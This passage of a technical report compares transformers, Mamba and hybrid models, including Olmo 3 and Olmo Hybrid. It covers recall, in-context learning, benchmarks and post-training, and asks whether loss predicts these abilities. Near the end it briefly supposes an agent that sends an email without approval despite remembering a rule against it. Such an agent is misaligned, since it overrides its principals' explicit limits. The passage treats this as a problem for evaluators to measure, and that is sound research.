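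The recall gap therefore depends on both the architecture and the training objective. A better objective narrows it, but softmax attention still gains more recall from the same training, and state size does not explain the gap at these lengths. A forecaster comparing two models with ordinary pretraining and equal loss should expect the fixed-state model to be worse at retrieving distant facts from exact cues. The forecaster also needs to know whether the developer trained the fixed-state model specifically for recall, because this cannot be inferred from the architecture or the loss.

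## Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning covers two abilities that need different kinds of memory. A model that has read five labeled forum posts and must label a sixth may have to infer the policy behind the labels. Once it has done so, it can forget the posts, and the policy may fit easily in a fixed-size state. If the sixth post closely resembles the second, the model can instead repeat the second post's label, but it needs the details of the earlier posts to find the match.

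### Inferring a rule

In 2024, two groups tested rule inference by training small models on that task alone. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues generated prompts of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, with a new random function f in each prompt. The model had to predict each value from the pairs before it. In linear regression, for example, f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of 20 unknown numbers, so 20 examples are generally enough to determine w exactly. The model can't store w in its weights because w changes with each prompt.

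Mamba matched a transformer of similar size on linear regression, on regression where only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, and on learning small neural networks. It fell behind on decision trees and on regression where misleading outliers replaced half the examples. It also failed to retrieve vectors accurately from a list of 32 key-value pairs. In sparse parity, each input is a list of ten values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them, so the model has to identify which two. Mamba succeeded on this task, while the transformer did no better than guessing. A hybrid of Mamba and attention layers did well on every task.

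In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained three Mamba models and three transformers from different seeds and plotted their error against the number of examples in the prompt. On linear regression, both architectures came close to the standard least-squares solution up to 40 examples, the number used in training. With longer prompts, all three Mamba models got substantially worse, while two of the three transformers barely changed. Two of the three transformers also clearly beat Mamba on decision trees.

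These models weren't trained on text, so the results can't show whether loss on text predicts rule inference. Grazzi and colleagues also tested pretrained language models on 27 short tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. Mamba-2.8B was about as accurate as the Pythia models and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. In the copying experiments, the same Mamba model did far worse than even the smallest Pythia tested. The 27 tasks require little new learning, since a model that learned Spanish in pretraining only needs the examples to identify the task as translation.

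### Gradient descent in the prompt

One theoretical explanation for the similar results on regression is that a model can carry out a calculation like gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Training normally uses gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps that each reduce the error.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a simplified one-layer Mamba learns to keep a running estimate h of w. After each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), it makes the update

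hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + (1 − α)(βyᵢxᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)

Here α is the decay factor and β is a constant. To predict the value for a new input, the model takes the dot product of that input with αh. This works because yᵢxᵢ equals w on average when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. In one dimension, yx is wx², and x² averages 1.

Updating an estimate after each example is called online gradient descent. According to earlier theory, a simplified transformer instead approximates a single step of gradient descent on all N examples, using the plain average of the products yᵢxᵢ. The transformer therefore gives every example nearly equal weight, while Mamba gives later examples more. Jiang and colleagues fixed the decay at a value that makes the first example count about half as much as the last.

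Their upper bound on Mamba's error is 3d(d + 1)/(2N), where d is the number of unknowns, and it shrinks with N as fast as the transformer's. But with 20 unknowns the bound is 630/N, and always predicting zero gives an error of 10, so the bound is useful only when N exceeds 63. The models that Grazzi and colleagues trained did much better than the bound with 40 examples. When the researchers read out a prediction after every layer, the error fell fairly steadily in both architectures, so the full models probably refine their answer several times.

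### NVIDIA's comparison at eight billion parameters

The most thorough comparison of retrieval from prompts is in NVIDIA's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with slightly more than eight billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The models shared a tokenizer, a context of 4,096 tokens and training settings such as the learning rate. The team then trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens.

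The paper compares these models at equal data and nearly equal size, but not at equal loss, and it gives no validation loss for any of them. The only validation losses it discusses come from design experiments, in which small hybrids had the lowest loss when about 8 percent of their layers were attention. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the large models performed similarly on five short benchmarks of commonsense and science, with the transformer averaging 67.9 percent, Mamba 68.1 and Mamba-2 68.6.

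MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, gave a very different result. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. In the standard format, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Training tokens | Cloze, five examples | Letters, no examples | Letters, five examples |
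|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 39.2% | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 39.3% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 38.2% | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | – | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | – | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | – | 51.5% | 53.6% |

The cloze scores suggest that all three smaller-budget models had learned about the same amount. Five examples of the letter format raised the transformer's score by 8 points and hardly changed the other two. The letter format was only part of the problem, because Mamba scored only 29.2 percent when the prompt listed the four options and the evaluator scored the full answer text. That was 10 points lower than its score with no options listed, even though the list included the correct answer.

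With 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap between the transformer and Mamba-2 shrank from 17.1 points to 1.4. More training data is the likely reason, although the longer runs also used larger batches and a higher learning rate. The transformer still gained more from the five examples, 4.4 points against 1.5 for Mamba-2. (The paper's text credits the 1.5-point gain to the hybrid, but its results table shows that it belongs to pure Mamba-2.)

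More training helped much less with phone-book lookup, the task that Jelassi and colleagues introduced. The transformer was almost always right up to its full context of 4,096 tokens. After the shorter training, Mamba and Mamba-2 began making mistakes at about 500 tokens, and even after the longer training, Mamba-2 was unreliable beyond about 1,000 tokens. The wrong numbers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the models had stored the entries, but imprecisely.

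Giving the name before the phone book helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. In the earlier experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, a small Mamba trained specifically for a similar task handled this order perfectly. Ordinary pretraining evidently doesn't teach Mamba to make such good use of seeing the name first.

Only four of the hybrid's 56 layers were attention layers, yet it looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens. It also beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average. On TREC, which tests classifying questions from many labeled examples, the hybrid scored 68.5 percent, compared with 68 percent for the transformer and 54 percent for pure Mamba-2.

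The hybrid did worse than the transformer on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. After further training at a context of 32,000 tokens, it scored 41.9, while the transformer scored 48.2. Small changes to a prompt also affected the hybrid's results more. But on a test of tracking variables through a long text, the transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example instead of applying the method, and it scored 0.35 percent, compared with 79.9 percent for the hybrid.

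### Induction heads and their substitutes

Transformers retrieve patterns from the prompt partly through induction heads. Like the two-layer copying method described earlier, an induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. Okpekpe and Orvieto describe earlier research in which these heads formed during the training of transformers with at least two layers, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved and the training loss dropped noticeably. Within one architecture, a drop in the loss can therefore show that this ability has appeared.

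Other architectures may solve the same task differently. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on associative recall (the lead author is not the Arora of *Zoology*). In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", the correct continuation is 3. They replaced the first C to remove the information needed to answer, then restored the original internal activity at a single position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the model recovered the correct answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for the largest models, with 32 pairs in the prompt.

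| Architecture | Original prompt | Key replaced | Restored at the value ("3") | Restored at the query (last "C") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the attention model, the first layer had already attached C to the 3, and the second layer could look it up there. Mamba and DeltaNet did the whole retrieval in the first layer, at the question's position. Based combines linear attention with short convolutions, but it worked like softmax attention. A fixed-state model can therefore learn induction too.

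Even in Mamba, the short convolution usually linked each key to its value, but it stored the link at the next key. Mamba couldn't learn this task without the convolution. On a harder task where keys and values were not always adjacent, it learned without the convolution by using a two-layer method like attention's. The architecture therefore doesn't fully determine the mechanism, and models with similar accuracy may respond differently to further training because their mechanisms differ.

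### A few heads behind the MMLU gap

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced performance on MMLU to a few heads in larger pretrained models. They removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, stopping just before its MMLU score collapsed. The shortened model still scored 66 percent on MMLU, although its average on tests of knowledge and common sense had fallen from 68.5 to 39 percent.

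Two heads in the last two remaining layers made this possible. The gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. One layer later, the aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks and gives the most weight to the one that ends the correct option. Disabling either head reduced the MMLU score to about 25 percent and left the knowledge scores unchanged.

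The state-space models had heads with the same two roles, but their attention-like patterns were blurrier and spread into neighboring tokens. One aggregate head was enough for the shortened Llama to keep 98 percent of its MMLU score. A Mamba-2 model needed two to keep 95 percent, and a Mamba model needed four to keep 86 percent. Disabling nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid, cut its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, so the hybrid relied on its attention layers for this step.

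The strongest evidence on the gap between architectures comes from swapping components between them. Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one at a time, then assembled them into a model. It scored 64 percent on knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, where Llama scored 67. Putting back one attention head raised the MMLU score to 44 percent, and a second raised it to 50, closing half the gap. A fully trained Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama reached 60.7 percent without any attention, so training can make up much of the difference, as it did in NVIDIA's comparison.

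Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and state-space models share one retrieval mechanism, which seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. They suggest that the small models trained on artificial tasks may not be representative of pretrained language models. The two papers also describe retrieval at different levels of detail, since both find that state-space models link pieces of information and then retrieve them.

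A fault in so few heads could easily have little effect on average loss on ordinary text, but it is visible in the loss on words that require the wider context. Disabling 20 of these heads in the full Llama model doubled its perplexity on LAMBADA, where the words are chosen for that reason, from 3.4 to 6.8, a rise of 0.7 nats. Average accuracy on the knowledge tasks fell by less than 4 points.

### Memorizing instead of reading the prompt

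A fixed-state model may also fail to use its prompt because training rewarded it for memorizing. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which each of P items has a usual label, but a fraction ε of the labels in any prompt are reversed. A model that memorizes the usual labels will be right most of the time, but it has to read the prompt to be right every time.

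In their simplified Mamba, the decay gate leaves a label with a fraction α of its original strength by the time the question arrives. At the start of training, the speed at which the model learns to read the prompt, relative to the speed at which it memorizes, is

Pα² / [(1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²]

With 100 items and 10 percent of labels reversed, this ratio is 14 when α is 0.5, so the model learns to read the prompt. When α is 0.05, the ratio is 0.28 and the model memorizes instead. A gate of 0.99 per entry reduces α to 0.05 after about 300 entries. The model can eventually stop relying on memorization, but the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. In experiments with full Mamba models, those with strong decay never stopped relying on it during training, although their memory was large enough.

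Loss may barely reflect the problem if prompts rarely contradict what the model has memorized. When 1 percent of labels are reversed, a perfect memorizer has a loss of only 0.056 nats on the labels, compared with zero for a model that reads them. Yet the memorizer is wrong whenever the prompt departs from the usual answer, such as when it gives a company policy that differs from common practice.

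Tong and colleagues found a related effect in language models that call software tools. They took Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens, and changed the decay rate just before fine-tuning. With weaker decay, the models chose the right tool somewhat more often and made fewer calls to invented tools. The pretraining was the same in every case, so pretraining loss couldn't have predicted the difference.

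Weak decay causes more errors in longer prompts, because the state fills up with irrelevant entries. With no decay, the simplified model's error rate is about Φ(−√(d/(ℓ − 1))), where d is the dimension of the keys and ℓ is the number of entries. For d = 64, that is 2 percent with 17 entries and 31 percent with 257. Strong decay removes much of this noise, but the model can then retrieve only recent entries.

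### Retrieval in hybrids

A few attention layers usually solve these retrieval problems, but the benefit depends on the task. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 150 million parameters to find a pair of tokens in a sequence and output the three tokens after it. Hybrids learned this faster than transformers and needed about a tenth as much data as pure state-space models. After training on sequences of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids were nearly perfect on sequences of 400.

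Another test used sequences in which the same pair appeared several times with different continuations, as in a prompt with contradictory examples. When the query came first, Mamba-2 predicted the last continuation more than 80 percent of the time. Transformers and hybrids with alternating layers predicted each continuation about equally often. If this carries over to language models, the last example in a prompt would affect a pure Mamba-2 model more than it would affect a transformer or one of these hybrids.

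Transformers did better at reporting a token's position in the sequence. They learned this after about 7 million examples and hybrids after about 12 million, while the pure state-space models had not learned it after 20 million. Early loss would have led a forecaster to pick the wrong architecture, because it began to fall for the state-space models after about 2 million examples, when the transformer had made almost no progress.

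At a larger scale, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compares one-billion-parameter models trained with equal compute. It reports that hybrids outperformed models with a single type of layer by up to 2.9 percent in accuracy on tests with examples in the prompt. The hybrids also had a better tradeoff between loss and generation speed, so their higher accuracy is not evidence that the architectures differ at equal loss.

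### Loss by token position

Evaluators can find out more about in-context learning from the same loss measurement by reporting it separately for each position in the text. The first tokens of a document are hard to predict because the model has little context. Later tokens are easier to predict if the model uses the preceding text, so the fall in loss from early to late positions measures how much the context helps.

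Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats over the first 1,000 tokens of each document and 2.4 over the next 1,000, and another has losses of 2.8 and 2.6. The first model's loss falls by 0.6 nats with the longer context and the second's by only 0.2, but the second makes up for this with better predictions at the start. Both average 2.7, so we can't tell from the average whether a model learns a lot from its prompt or relies on what it memorized in training.

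Grazzi and colleagues applied the same idea to regression, plotting performance by number of examples instead of token position. Mamba's performance deteriorated after 40 examples, which an average over shorter prompts would have missed. Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured accuracy at each position during training and found that state-space models first learned to handle tokens near the beginning and end of the sequence, while the transformer learned all positions at about the same time.

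Position curves are better at detecting broad use of context than exact retrieval. A document's topic and style help with many later tokens, whereas few tokens depend on retrieving a particular name. As the recall-token measurements showed, a large deficit on those few tokens barely changes an average. Averaging within each position dilutes the deficit in the same way, so detecting poor retrieval requires selecting the tokens that depend on it.

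Average loss is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model can infer a simple rule from a few short examples, or recognize from them which familiar task to perform. The evidence is limited to small models and short prompts, and even there decision trees and sparse parity are exceptions. Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can retrieve a label, an option or a phone number from its prompt. To predict retrieval, a forecaster needs to know whether the model has any attention layers and how long it trained. The forecaster should also test the model with the material in the prompt, since the cloze version of MMLU would not have shown a gap of 17 points.

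## Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid: a near-matched pair at seven billion parameters

NVIDIA matched data and settings closely in its comparison at eight billion parameters, but published no validation losses. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did publish losses for a similar pair, the transformer Olmo 3 7B and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid 7B. Ai2 also gave both models nearly the same post-training, so researchers can compare them as assistants as well as base models.

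### What Ai2 changed

In Olmo 3, three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole context. To make Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the full-attention layers. Both models can therefore look up any earlier token in a quarter of their layers. They share a tokenizer and most of the training recipe, but Ai2 also made some smaller changes.

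| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three of every four layers | Attention over 4,096 tokens | Gated DeltaNet |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Pretraining data | Olmo 3 7B mix | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning rate | Custom schedule in several pieces | Smooth decay to 10% of its peak |
| Final held-out loss | 2.17 nats | 2.14 nats |

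The change of data is the most serious of these, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining data has a much larger effect than architecture on how one loss translates into another. Merrill and colleagues report that a preliminary hybrid run on the older mix showed similar trends early in training. Ai2 mentions the improved mix in its *2026 03 newsletter* (2026) but argues that the efficiency gains come from the architecture, because both models train at the same speed. Equal speed shows that the hybrid's advantage didn't come from more computing time per token, but it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

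Smaller experiments with identical data help to separate them. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers and hybrids in seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each at five training lengths. They fitted the losses to a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and tokens. A lower B means a model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

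Extrapolated to seven billion parameters, the fitted laws predict that a transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss. The hybrid would therefore need 40 percent fewer tokens, close to the 35 percent reduction that Ai2 observed on web text in the full-size runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.91 to 3.47, so it doesn't rule out that the hybrid has no advantage. Still, the architecture alone could plausibly explain the hybrid's lower loss.

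### Ahead on MMLU at equal loss

Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on Common Crawl, a collection of general web text, with 35 percent fewer tokens, and Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, so the hybrid matched its MMLU score after about 3.1 trillion and its loss after about 3.9 trillion. Unless the hybrid's MMLU score fell between those two points, it was ahead on MMLU at equal loss.

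Olmo Hybrid's lead on MMLU was probably only a few points. By the end of pretraining, the hybrid led by 3.4 points on multiple-choice questions in science and technology and by 3.6 on other multiple-choice questions, and both groups include parts of MMLU.

On at least one other benchmark, the hybrid performed worse than Olmo 3 at equal loss. Merrill and colleagues plotted six more benchmarks, on which the hybrid matched Olmo 3's final performance with 19 to 58 percent fewer tokens. On the benchmark with the 19 percent saving, it needed about 4.9 trillion tokens, a trillion more than it needed to match Olmo 3's loss. A forecaster who relied on Common Crawl loss would have predicted too low a score for the hybrid on some benchmarks and too high a score on others.

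There are several reasons for caution:

- Common Crawl is only one kind of text. The hybrid may have had a lower loss on textbooks or scientific papers at the same point, which could explain its MMLU lead without any appeal to architecture.
- Loss usually drops as developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run. This comparison sets a finished Olmo 3 against a hybrid about two-thirds of the way through its training, when its learning rate was still around a third of its peak. Lowering it might have changed loss and MMLU by different amounts. In the scaling experiments, the team avoided this problem by lowering the rate to zero before each measurement.
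- The improved data mix may have taught the hybrid more academic material without lowering its loss on web pages as much.
- Ai2 trained each model only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

The result is therefore evidence against loss as a sufficient statistic, but it isn't conclusive. A fairer test would train both models on the same data mix and compare finished runs with equal loss.

### How different abilities can produce the same loss

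The same paper includes a theoretical model that may explain such differences. It treats language modeling as a large number of separate tasks, some much more common than others. When a language model learns a task, its loss falls on the tokens that depend on that task. An architecture that can express a task exactly may need fewer parameters and examples to learn it, or may reach a lower loss on it.

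Merrill and colleagues use this model to explain why hybrids learn more efficiently. The model also implies that a transformer and a hybrid could reach the same loss by learning different tasks.

The researchers also trained four-layer models on artificial code to find out what each architecture can learn. One task required following a series of changes to five variables. Another required looking up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. A third combined them by requiring the model to track which position a variable pointed to and then read that position. The table gives each model's accuracy at the hardest setting, with 128 changes, 128 list entries, or both.

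| Model | Tracking variables | Looking up an entry | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid without sign reversal | 36% | 100% | 57% |

The last row leaves out the doubled β that makes sign reversal possible. Without it, the small hybrid could no longer track long series of changes. But removing it made almost no difference in language models with one billion parameters. On a set of math, code and question-answering tasks, the hybrid averaged 0.669 bits per byte with sign reversal and 0.667 without it.

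These two language models are nearly loss-matched on those tasks, but their designs differ greatly in what they can learn when trained for it. The experiments don't show that the language models themselves differ at tracking variables, because ordinary text may not teach either one to do it over 128 steps. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the similar scaling may conflict with their theory, and that some other property of Gated DeltaNet could explain the hybrid's efficiency.

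### Mixed results from a lower loss

The hybrid finished pretraining with a lower loss than Olmo 3 but did worse on code and general question answering. Ai2 then trained both models on selected high-quality data in a shorter stage called mid-training.

| Tests | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
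| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Ranking the two models by loss would have given the wrong order for code at the end of pretraining and the right order after mid-training. Differences in training, rather than architecture, may explain the reversal. For the hybrid, Ai2 doubled the batch size, filtered the mid-training data further and merged two runs, following its recipe for the larger Olmo 3 32B. The benchmark groups also cover varied skills. After pretraining, the hybrid led in the math group but trailed by 2.5 points on DeepMind Math, a separate set of generated problems.

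Which model scored higher also depended on context length. Ai2 extended both models to longer contexts and tested them on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts in long texts. When both were extended with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, Olmo 3 scored higher at 4,000 tokens (95.8 to 92.8), but the hybrid scored higher at 64,000 (76.9 to 70.9). Extending the hybrid with DroPE, which removes the position encoding, raised its score at 64,000 tokens to 85.0. Ai2 didn't report results for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so only the YaRN results give a fair comparison.

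Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that the hybrid overtakes Olmo 3 at 8,000 tokens. This may be partly because 8,000 tokens is the first tested length at which Olmo 3's windowed layers can't take in the whole text. The hybrid's remaining attention layers are probably essential to its result, since Falcon Mamba, a model of similar size with no attention, scored zero at 64,000 tokens.

### Which tokens each model predicts better

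*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* breaks down the difference in loss by token. The researchers ran the released Olmo models on the same passages of prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For each token, they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's. If the transformer gave the correct token a probability of 0.25 and the hybrid gave it 0.26, the gap would be ln(0.26/0.25), or 0.039 nats in the hybrid's favor.

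They then labeled the tokens by type and averaged the gaps for each type. The hybrid had lower loss on most types, but by different amounts. On content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, its loss was 0.0384 nats lower. On function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", it was 0.0238 nats lower. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how common and how difficult the tokens were, where they occurred in the text, and whether they had appeared before.

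The hybrid similarly had a larger advantage on opening brackets than on closing ones in every kind of text tested. A writer can open a bracket almost anywhere, but the preceding text largely determines which bracket must close it. Long repeated sequences also largely determine what comes next, and the hybrid's advantage nearly disappears on them.

The researchers offer a mathematical reason for part of this pattern. If a model has already narrowed the next token to a class with V members, further context can lower its expected loss by at most ln V. For a choice between two brackets, the limit is 0.69 nats. But the limit is too loose to explain much of the difference between content and function words. Even for a class of 100 function words, it is 4.6 nats, nearly 200 times the gap the researchers measured.

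They also tested three abilities directly, with 32 to 1,024 tokens between the relevant information and the answer:

- Pronoun memory: the text introduces a man and a woman with different jobs, and the model must later choose "he" or "she" for one of the jobs. The hybrid favored the correct pronoun more strongly and was usually more accurate.
- Entity tracking: the text gives two people different attributes, and the model must later name the person with one of them. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate distances.
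- Closing a structure: the text opens a bracket or an HTML tag, and the model must later close it. The transformer had the lower loss at every distance.

These results fit the idea that recurrent layers help a model keep track of a situation, while attention helps it reuse visible text. But the templates were narrow, and the analysis didn't isolate what individual layers contribute. The study also describes the two models' data as closely matched, although Olmo Hybrid used the newer mix, and better data could itself help most with content words.

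### Can filtered losses isolate an ability?

The researchers next tried the same approach on three one-billion-parameter models trained on matched data: a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Gated DeltaNet model. The transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet model had roughly the same average loss, especially late in training, so comparing them is in effect a loss-matched comparison of attention with a fixed-state model.

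The models had similar average losses, but on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five tokens, the Gated DeltaNet model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of either model with attention. Slightly better predictions on other tokens made up for this.

A second filter kept only the ten types of content-bearing word on which the larger hybrid had the biggest lead, and removed words that completed repeated sequences. On the remaining words, the hybrid did best, followed by the Gated DeltaNet model and then the transformer. The largest gap between the hybrid and the transformer was about 0.12 nats, twice the largest gap when all tokens were included.

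The repetition filter comes closer to isolating an ability, because its definition depends only on the text. But it can include stock phrases that the model may have memorized, which Arora and colleagues exclude from their recall tokens. Predicting repeated text well also doesn't guarantee good answers, as Lindqvist and Orvieto found when they gave recall tokens more weight in training.

The content-word filter is harder to interpret. The researchers chose its word types because the larger hybrid did well on them, so we should expect it to favor hybrids. It did so in separate, smaller models, which shows that the pattern is consistent. But predicting a noun can depend on tracking a situation in one sentence and on near-copying in another, so the filter may pick out a mixture of abilities that happens to favor recurrent layers.

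Both filters add almost no overhead to ordinary validation. They can show that two models with equal loss differ, and roughly where, but finding out what the difference means in use requires testing the behavior itself.

### The same lessons, different assistants

To turn the base models into assistants, Ai2 fine-tuned each on worked reasoning examples, then on ordinary instructions and responses, and finally with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. Both models had the same instruction and preference data, but the first stage differed slightly because the hybrid also trained on examples of using software tools. The table gives the hybrid's score minus Olmo 3's after each stage.

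| Test | Reasoning examples | Instruction examples | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | +5.6 | +4.8 | +4.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | +0.5 | −3.7 | −12.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | −3.4 | 0.0 | −13.4 |
| AlpacaEval (answer quality, judged by a model) | +5.1 | +3.8 | +13.0 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | +2.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| IFBench (a harder test of the same kind) | +1.6 | +1.6 | +4.0 |

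The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge through all three stages, but DPO changed the two models' scores on other tests by different amounts. Both scored 6.7 percent on AIME 2024 before DPO. Afterward, Olmo 3 scored 23.5 percent and the hybrid 10.1 percent. On AlpacaEval, Olmo 3 gained 21.5 points and the hybrid 30.7. Since the hybrid started with the lower pretraining loss, a forecaster using loss alone would have expected it to do at least as well as Olmo 3 on every test.

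We would expect a result like this if the two architectures respond differently to the same training. It doesn't prove that they do, because the base models already differed in loss, data and long-context training. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the post-training data, which Ai2 developed for Olmo 3, may suit the hybrid less well.

The instruction-following results are inconclusive. After DPO, each model scores higher on one of the two tests, and the evaluators sampled only one answer per prompt, so differences of this size could be chance. Both tests also check only the model's next answer after an instruction, so they don't measure whether it still follows the instruction many thousands of tokens later.

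The comparison stops at DPO because Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* model card lists no version of the hybrid that went through the final reinforcement-learning stage. That stage raised Olmo 3's AIME 2024 score from 23.5 to 44.3.

### Rounding errors as a rival explanation

Some of the hybrid's weak scores may come from the software that generated its answers. Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply unless they turned off two of that software's optimizations. One was compilation, which reorganizes calculations to run faster and can slightly change how results are rounded.

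Such small changes may matter more in a model with recurrent layers. A Gated DeltaNet layer rewrites its whole state at every token, whereas attention doesn't change the keys and values it has stored. A 16-bit state is therefore rounded about 30,000 times in a 30,000-token answer, and the errors can build up. When the team turned compilation back on but stored the state in 32-bit numbers, the scores recovered, which is good evidence that rounding was part of the problem. The sample code in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO* now uses 32-bit storage.

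Rounding could explain why the hybrid did badly on competition math, where answers can be very long. Merrill and colleagues say that better inference software might narrow the remaining gap. But rounding probably isn't the main cause of the large deficits after DPO. The models trained on reasoning examples should produce the longest answers, yet among these models the hybrid trailed by only 3.4 points on AIME 2024. Storing the state in 32 bits also brought scores back to about the same level as turning off the optimizations, with no further improvement reported. It seems more likely that the hybrid responded differently to DPO, but settling the question would require repeating both the training and the evaluation.

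Evaluators normally calculate pretraining loss on existing text, so forecasters who rely on it may miss errors that build up only when the model generates a long answer.

### A safety score with no hybrid in it

Merrill and colleagues say that they did not examine how switching to a hybrid architecture affects safety. The hybrid's model card seems to fill this gap with a row of safety scores that begins 89.2, 90.2 and 87.3. The table's first two columns are for the hybrid after instruction training and after DPO, so a reader could easily take 89.2 and 90.2 as the hybrid's scores.

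The safety scores on the hybrid's card are Olmo 3's. The table has eleven columns, but the safety row has only nine values, which match the nine columns on Ai2's card for Olmo 3. In that order, 89.2 is Olmo 3's score after instruction training, 90.2 is its score after DPO, and 87.3 is the final version's score after reinforcement learning. The hybrid's card has no safety score for the hybrid itself.

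Even a correctly labeled score would be hard to interpret, because the card doesn't list the tests behind it. Safety averages often combine refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A model that scores 95 percent on the first and 85 percent on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but the two models pose different risks. Olmo 3's own score fell by 2.9 points between the DPO version and the final version, with no change in architecture or pretraining loss, so a gap of that size between Olmo 3 and the hybrid would be weak evidence about architecture. An overall score also wouldn't show whether the hybrid gives in to mistaken users more often than Olmo 3. Measuring that would require a separate test of both models.

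## Holding to instructions over long contexts

No published experiment appears to have compared how well two architectures retain instructions at equal pretraining loss. Such an experiment would give a transformer and a fixed-state or hybrid model the same rule, then the same tens of thousands of tokens of text, and check whether each model still followed the rule. The two Olmo models would be good candidates, but Ai2's instruction tests cover only the answer right after the instruction. Existing evidence covers parts of the problem, mostly from models whose losses are unmatched or unpublished.

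When an agent breaks a rule from the start of its context, it may have lost access to the rule, or it may still have access and disobey anyway. An evaluator can try to tell these cases apart by asking the agent to repeat the rule. If an agent has just sent an email without approval and can still quote the rule against doing so, that suggests it remembered the rule and disobeyed it. The check is imperfect because the question may prompt the agent to recall a rule that it failed to recall while writing the email.

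Architecture directly affects how well a model retains an instruction over a long context. Whether the model follows the instruction also depends on how heavily it weights the instruction against later text and patterns learned in pretraining, and post-training can change that weighting.

### How a rule loses its influence

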